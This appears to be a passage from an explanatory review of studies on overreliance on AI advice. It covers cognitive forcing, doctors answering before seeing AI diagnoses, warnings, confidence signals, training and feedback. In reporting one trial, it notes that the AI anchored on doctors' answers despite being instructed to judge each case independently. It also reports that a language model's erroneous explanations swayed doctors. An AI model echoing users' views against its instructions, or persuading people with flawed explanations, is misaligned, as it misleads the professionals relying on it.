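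The researchers also compared participants by *need for cognition*, which is how much a person enjoys mental effort. When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs raised the share of fully correct answers (the right ingredient and the best substitute) from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy effort and from 3% to 6% among the others. The second increase could be due to chance. For finding the ingredient alone, both groups improved by similar amounts, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%. Whether forcing designs mainly help people who enjoy mental effort therefore depends on the measure used.

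Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, and three forcing designs did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested partial explanations, which left people to work out the rest themselves. In two studies, with 264 and 210 people, participants looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. This fits the maze experiments described earlier, where people caught more errors when checking was easy. On tasks like these, making checking easier may be better than making people work harder.

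Professionals may tolerate more friction than online volunteers. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes the opinion that professionals may accept friction when the stakes are high, while consumers usually abandon systems that make demands on them. The meal experiment can't test this.

### Doctors who answer first

In a randomised trial in 2024 and 2025, Everett, Bunning and colleagues varied whether 70 American doctors saw an AI's diagnosis before or after giving their own (*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, preprint, 2025). One group saw a diagnosis from a customised GPT-4 first. The other worked through the case with ordinary references and then pasted their answers into the system, which gave its own diagnosis and compared the two. The researchers reminded both groups that the AI's output could contain errors.

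Doctors scored 75% with ordinary references, 82% when they answered first and then used the AI, and 85% when the AI answered first. The three-point difference between the two orders could be chance (95% confidence interval from 1.7 points in favour of doctors answering first to 7.6 in favour of the AI answering first). On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group did significantly better, by 8.9 points. Doctors who answered first took about a minute longer per case, but this could also be chance.

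In this trial the AI scored 87% by itself, so anchoring on its answers usually improved a doctor's score. That means the trial can't show whether answering first protects doctors when the AI is wrong. It does show a disadvantage of answering first when the AI is the better diagnostician, since doctors who have committed to a worse answer may be slow to give it up.

After the doctors who answered first consulted the AI, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12. Chanda and colleagues found a similar pattern among dermatologists who also answered first, who corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Rating the citations was a form of forced checking, and the software highlighted the relevant sentences, but citations that seemed to support a wrong answer still misled many of the doctors.

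Everett and colleagues also found that the AI anchored on the doctors' answers, even though they had instructed it to analyse each case independently before considering them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases where it had been given them, but only 3% where it hadn't. Someone who wants an independent second opinion from a chatbot should therefore write down her answer without showing it to the chatbot.

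Professionals who form an opinion before seeing the AI's can still become falsely confident. In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) found that psychologists trusted an AI's recommendations more, and accepted them more often, when they matched the psychologists' own judgment. Agreement is some evidence that both are right, but if both have made the same mistake, answering first will make the psychologist surer of it.

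Help that comes after a professional's own work can be valuable. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics, where some of the 106 clinicians had a language model that flagged possible errors in their work. Those clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than the others, or about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits. The share of patients who later said they weren't feeling better was 3.8% with the tool and 4.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. No safety report described a case where the tool's advice had actively caused harm, but such reports include only the harm that somebody noticed. The study compared having the tool with not having it, so it can't show whether it mattered that the help came after the clinicians' own work.

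### Warnings

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked 175 students to play clinicians diagnosing a fictitious disease. The students had to judge whether dark or light cells were more common in each tissue sample, which they could do well without help. A simulated AI gave the wrong answer for the ten samples, out of 60, that had 40% dark cells. The researchers told one group that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another that 80% were correct, and a third nothing about its accuracy.

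The uninformed students followed more and more of the wrong advice as they went on. By the second half of the task, they made significantly more errors on the samples with wrong advice than students who had heard that 20% of recommendations were wrong. Students who had heard that 80% were correct fell in between and didn't differ reliably from either group.

The uninformed students estimated afterwards that the AI was wrong 22% of the time, close to the true figure of 17%, yet they had still followed it. The other groups guessed 27% and 35%. The warning therefore seems not to have corrected an inflated opinion of the AI. It may have worked by reminding people to look, or by making them too pessimistic about the AI.

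In a third experiment, students who received a general warning about AI errors still made more errors than students who had no AI. The main measure in these experiments covers only samples where the AI was wrong, so it doesn't show how often the warnings led people to reject good advice. Rejecting good advice would have done little harm here because the students could see the answer for themselves, but a warning could do more harm on a harder task.

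In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (2025), Spearing, Gile and colleagues tested warnings on material that readers couldn't easily check. In two experiments with 1,223 people, some read a one-sided article by ChatGPT in favour of "trickle-down" economics, the theory that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. They then rated their agreement with related statements. The article influenced people about equally whether the byline named ChatGPT or a human author.

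Some participants first read a 174-word warning explaining why AI text can be biased or false. It lowered their trust in AI-generated information in general, but didn't significantly reduce the article's influence. The disclaimer "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." changed neither trust nor the article's influence. In the second experiment, correcting the article's claims reduced its influence, and combining the correction with the warning eliminated it.

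A general warning about AI can lower a reader's confidence in everything AI writes, but it can't show her which claims are false, so it may change her calibration without improving her discrimination. Only the correction identified what was wrong with this article. The statements were also partly matters of opinion, and agreeing with one is less clearly a mistake than accepting a wrong diagnosis. The experiment didn't test whether the warning made people doubt accurate AI articles, which seems the most likely error for a broad warning to cause.

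### Signals about a single answer

If people trust answers too much because they sound sure, marking the doubtful ones should help. Buçinca's participants who saw the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure of a suggestion did no better than those who saw only the explanation. This counts somewhat against the fluency account, although the participants may have been unable to find a better answer. However, in experiments described earlier, people judged answers better when hedges matched the model's own confidence, and when an evidence display was always right.

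An AI can give a stronger signal by withholding predictions that are uncertain. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians. On cases where the AI was inaccurate, they made the right diagnosis 53% of the time when it always showed its prediction and 62% when it withheld uncertain ones. They wrongly diagnosed 21% of healthy patients, down from 44%, but missed 46% of real cases, up from 44%, so all of the benefit came from fewer false alarms. The paper's main analysis found an increase in missed cases, possibly because clinicians take a withheld prediction as a sign that nothing is wrong, which would be an omission error.

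Citations are a less reliable signal. Chanda and colleagues cite a study in which even randomly chosen citations raised people's trust in a language model's answers. They suggest that systems show whether a source proves the answer or is only about the same subject. Explanations carry a similar risk. *AI Consilium* describes a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which a language model's explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

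### Accountability and pay

Skitka had found only a correlation between feeling relieved of responsibility and following wrong instructions, so in 2000 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested the link by making some students accountable for their performance. Those accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer of the errors that automation bias causes. This suggests that some of the errors came from a lack of care, which the students could correct when they had a reason to.

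Payment has had less consistent effects. In the experiments described earlier, it reduced overreliance in the maze task but made no clear difference for people reviewing emissions figures or radiologists reading chest X-rays. A reward may help only when more effort would expose the error. Anyone with enough patience can trace a path through a maze, but a bonus doesn't teach a reviewer the reporting rules, and a radiologist may count the same evidence twice however hard she tries.

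Accountability can also lead people to reject good advice. In the experiment on image concerns described earlier, people became less accurate when they cared about how they looked to others. A lawyer whose partners will ask "Did you just copy this from the AI?" has a reason to change parts of its answer that were right. It is probably safer to hold her responsible for the quality of her memo than for how much of it she wrote herself.

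### Training in AI use

Few experiments isolate the effect of training. Wrong advice still misled doctors who had taken the 20-hour course described in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, but the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so it can't show whether the course reduced the harm. The trial of 60 doctors in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* has the same limitation. The consultant experiment compared people with and without training, and the trained group did no better on the task where the AI failed.

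A useful trial would randomly assign doctors to take the course or not, then give both groups a mix of right and wrong advice. If the course taught doctors to judge the advice, they would reject more of the wrong advice but no more of the right advice, whereas if it only made them more suspicious, they would reject more of both.

A general course on AI may not help much. It can teach people that language models make things up, but the students in Vicente and Matute's experiment already had a fair idea of how often their AI failed. A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis may know that the model is fallible but lack the medical knowledge to recognize the error. Teaching people which checks expose which errors might help more. In the coding experiment described earlier, most people who missed a hidden defect had run some check, but not one that could have found it.

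A 20-hour course also has to prevent quite a few errors to be worthwhile. The doctors had 75 minutes for six cases, so at that rate they could have diagnosed 96 in the same time.

### What people need in order to learn from feedback

To learn from experience when to trust a tool, people need to find out what the right answer was while they still remember how they decided and are still using the same model. They also need to know how both the AI's answer and their own would have turned out.

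Suppose an analyst and an AI tool each predict whether 200 clients will renew their contracts, and they disagree about 30. The AI proves right on 20 of these and the analyst on 10. If she reviews those 30 cases, she may find a pattern in when each was right.

| | Disagreements | Analyst right | AI right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients she knows personally | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Other clients | 18 | 2 | 16 |

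If she always keeps her own prediction, she gets 10 of the 30 right, and if she always follows the AI, she gets 20. If she trusts herself about clients she knows and the AI about the rest, she gets 24. She would want more cases before relying on this rule, but she could find it only because she had recorded her own predictions before seeing the AI's. Answering first has this benefit even if it does nothing to prevent anchoring.

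Much professional work provides no such record. A lawyer may not learn for years whether a contract clause holds up, and by then she will be using a different model. A recruiter can see how the people she hired are doing, but not how the people she rejected would have done, so if she follows an AI's advice to reject a good candidate, she will never find out. A writer who starts from an AI draft doesn't know what she would have written without it. People also don't see how long a task would have taken without AI, which explains why using it doesn't correct their beliefs about the time it saves, and may even entrench them.

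The feedback that does arrive can be misleading. A doctor will probably hear about it if she follows a wrong recommendation and harms a patient, but she may not if she rejects a correct one and orders an unnecessary test. She will then remember the AI's failures better than her own and come to rely on it too little. When errors stay hidden, such as a wrong figure in a report that nobody reads closely, people are more likely to rely on AI too much.

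When errors are rare, users learn slowly even from complete feedback. Suppose a user checks 20 answers from a tool and finds no errors. This will happen 36% of the time if the tool is wrong in 5% of cases and 12% if it is wrong in 10%, so she still can't tell which error rate her tool has.

The experiments where feedback seemed to help had none of these problems. People solving puzzles or fixing code learned within minutes whether they had been right. But neither experiment isolates the effect of feedback, and the coders may have improved through practice alone. An employer could create similar conditions by slipping answers with known errors into ordinary work and telling people straight away whether they caught them. The employer would also need to include some surprising but correct answers, or people will learn to reject whatever looks odd.

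### Letting the better party decide

Most of these remedies try to improve how people use AI advice. An alternative is to let either the person or the AI decide alone, whichever is more accurate.

| | People alone | People with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues, forcing designs | 42% | 57% | 75% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 71% | 83% | 87.5% |
| Everett and colleagues, doctor first | 75% | 82% | 87% |
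| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87% |

In all of these experiments, people improved with AI but did no better than the AI alone, although in Everett's trial the AI's lead could be due to chance. The review *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that clinicians using a language model didn't consistently outperform the model alone. HIFA's *Generative AI and the clinical encounter* reproduces the abstract of an analysis of 52 clinical studies, which found that people and AI rarely combine their strengths fully.

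Keeping a person involved also takes time. In Everett's trial, doctors with AI spent ten to twelve minutes on each case. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that in the trial on treatment decisions mentioned earlier, GPT-4 raised doctors' scores by 6.5 points and added about two minutes per case. Wang and colleagues found no overall effect of AI on time, but their estimate is based on only three studies and ranges from about four minutes saved to five minutes added.

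The medical comparisons also favour the AI because they use written cases, in which the facts have already been gathered. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight in high-risk uses, so an employer may not be allowed to remove the person, even if the AI is more accurate.

Dividing the cases between AI and clinicians may be better. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a proposal by Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on the chest X-ray experiment. The AI would read the cases it is confident about, and clinicians would read the rest, seeing the AI's opinion only when they were unsure.

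Suppose an AI is confident about 60 of 100 scans and gets 57 of them right. It gets only 22 of the other 40 right, for a total of 79. A radiologist who is right 75% of the time on both kinds of scan would get 30 of those 40 right. If she read only those, the total would rise to 87 and she would do less than half of the work. But the gain depends on the AI being right more often when it is confident. If the AI were right 79% of the time regardless of its confidence, dividing the scans this way would give about 77 correct answers, two fewer than the AI alone. A hospital would therefore have to test the AI's confidence on scans with known diagnoses before dividing the work.
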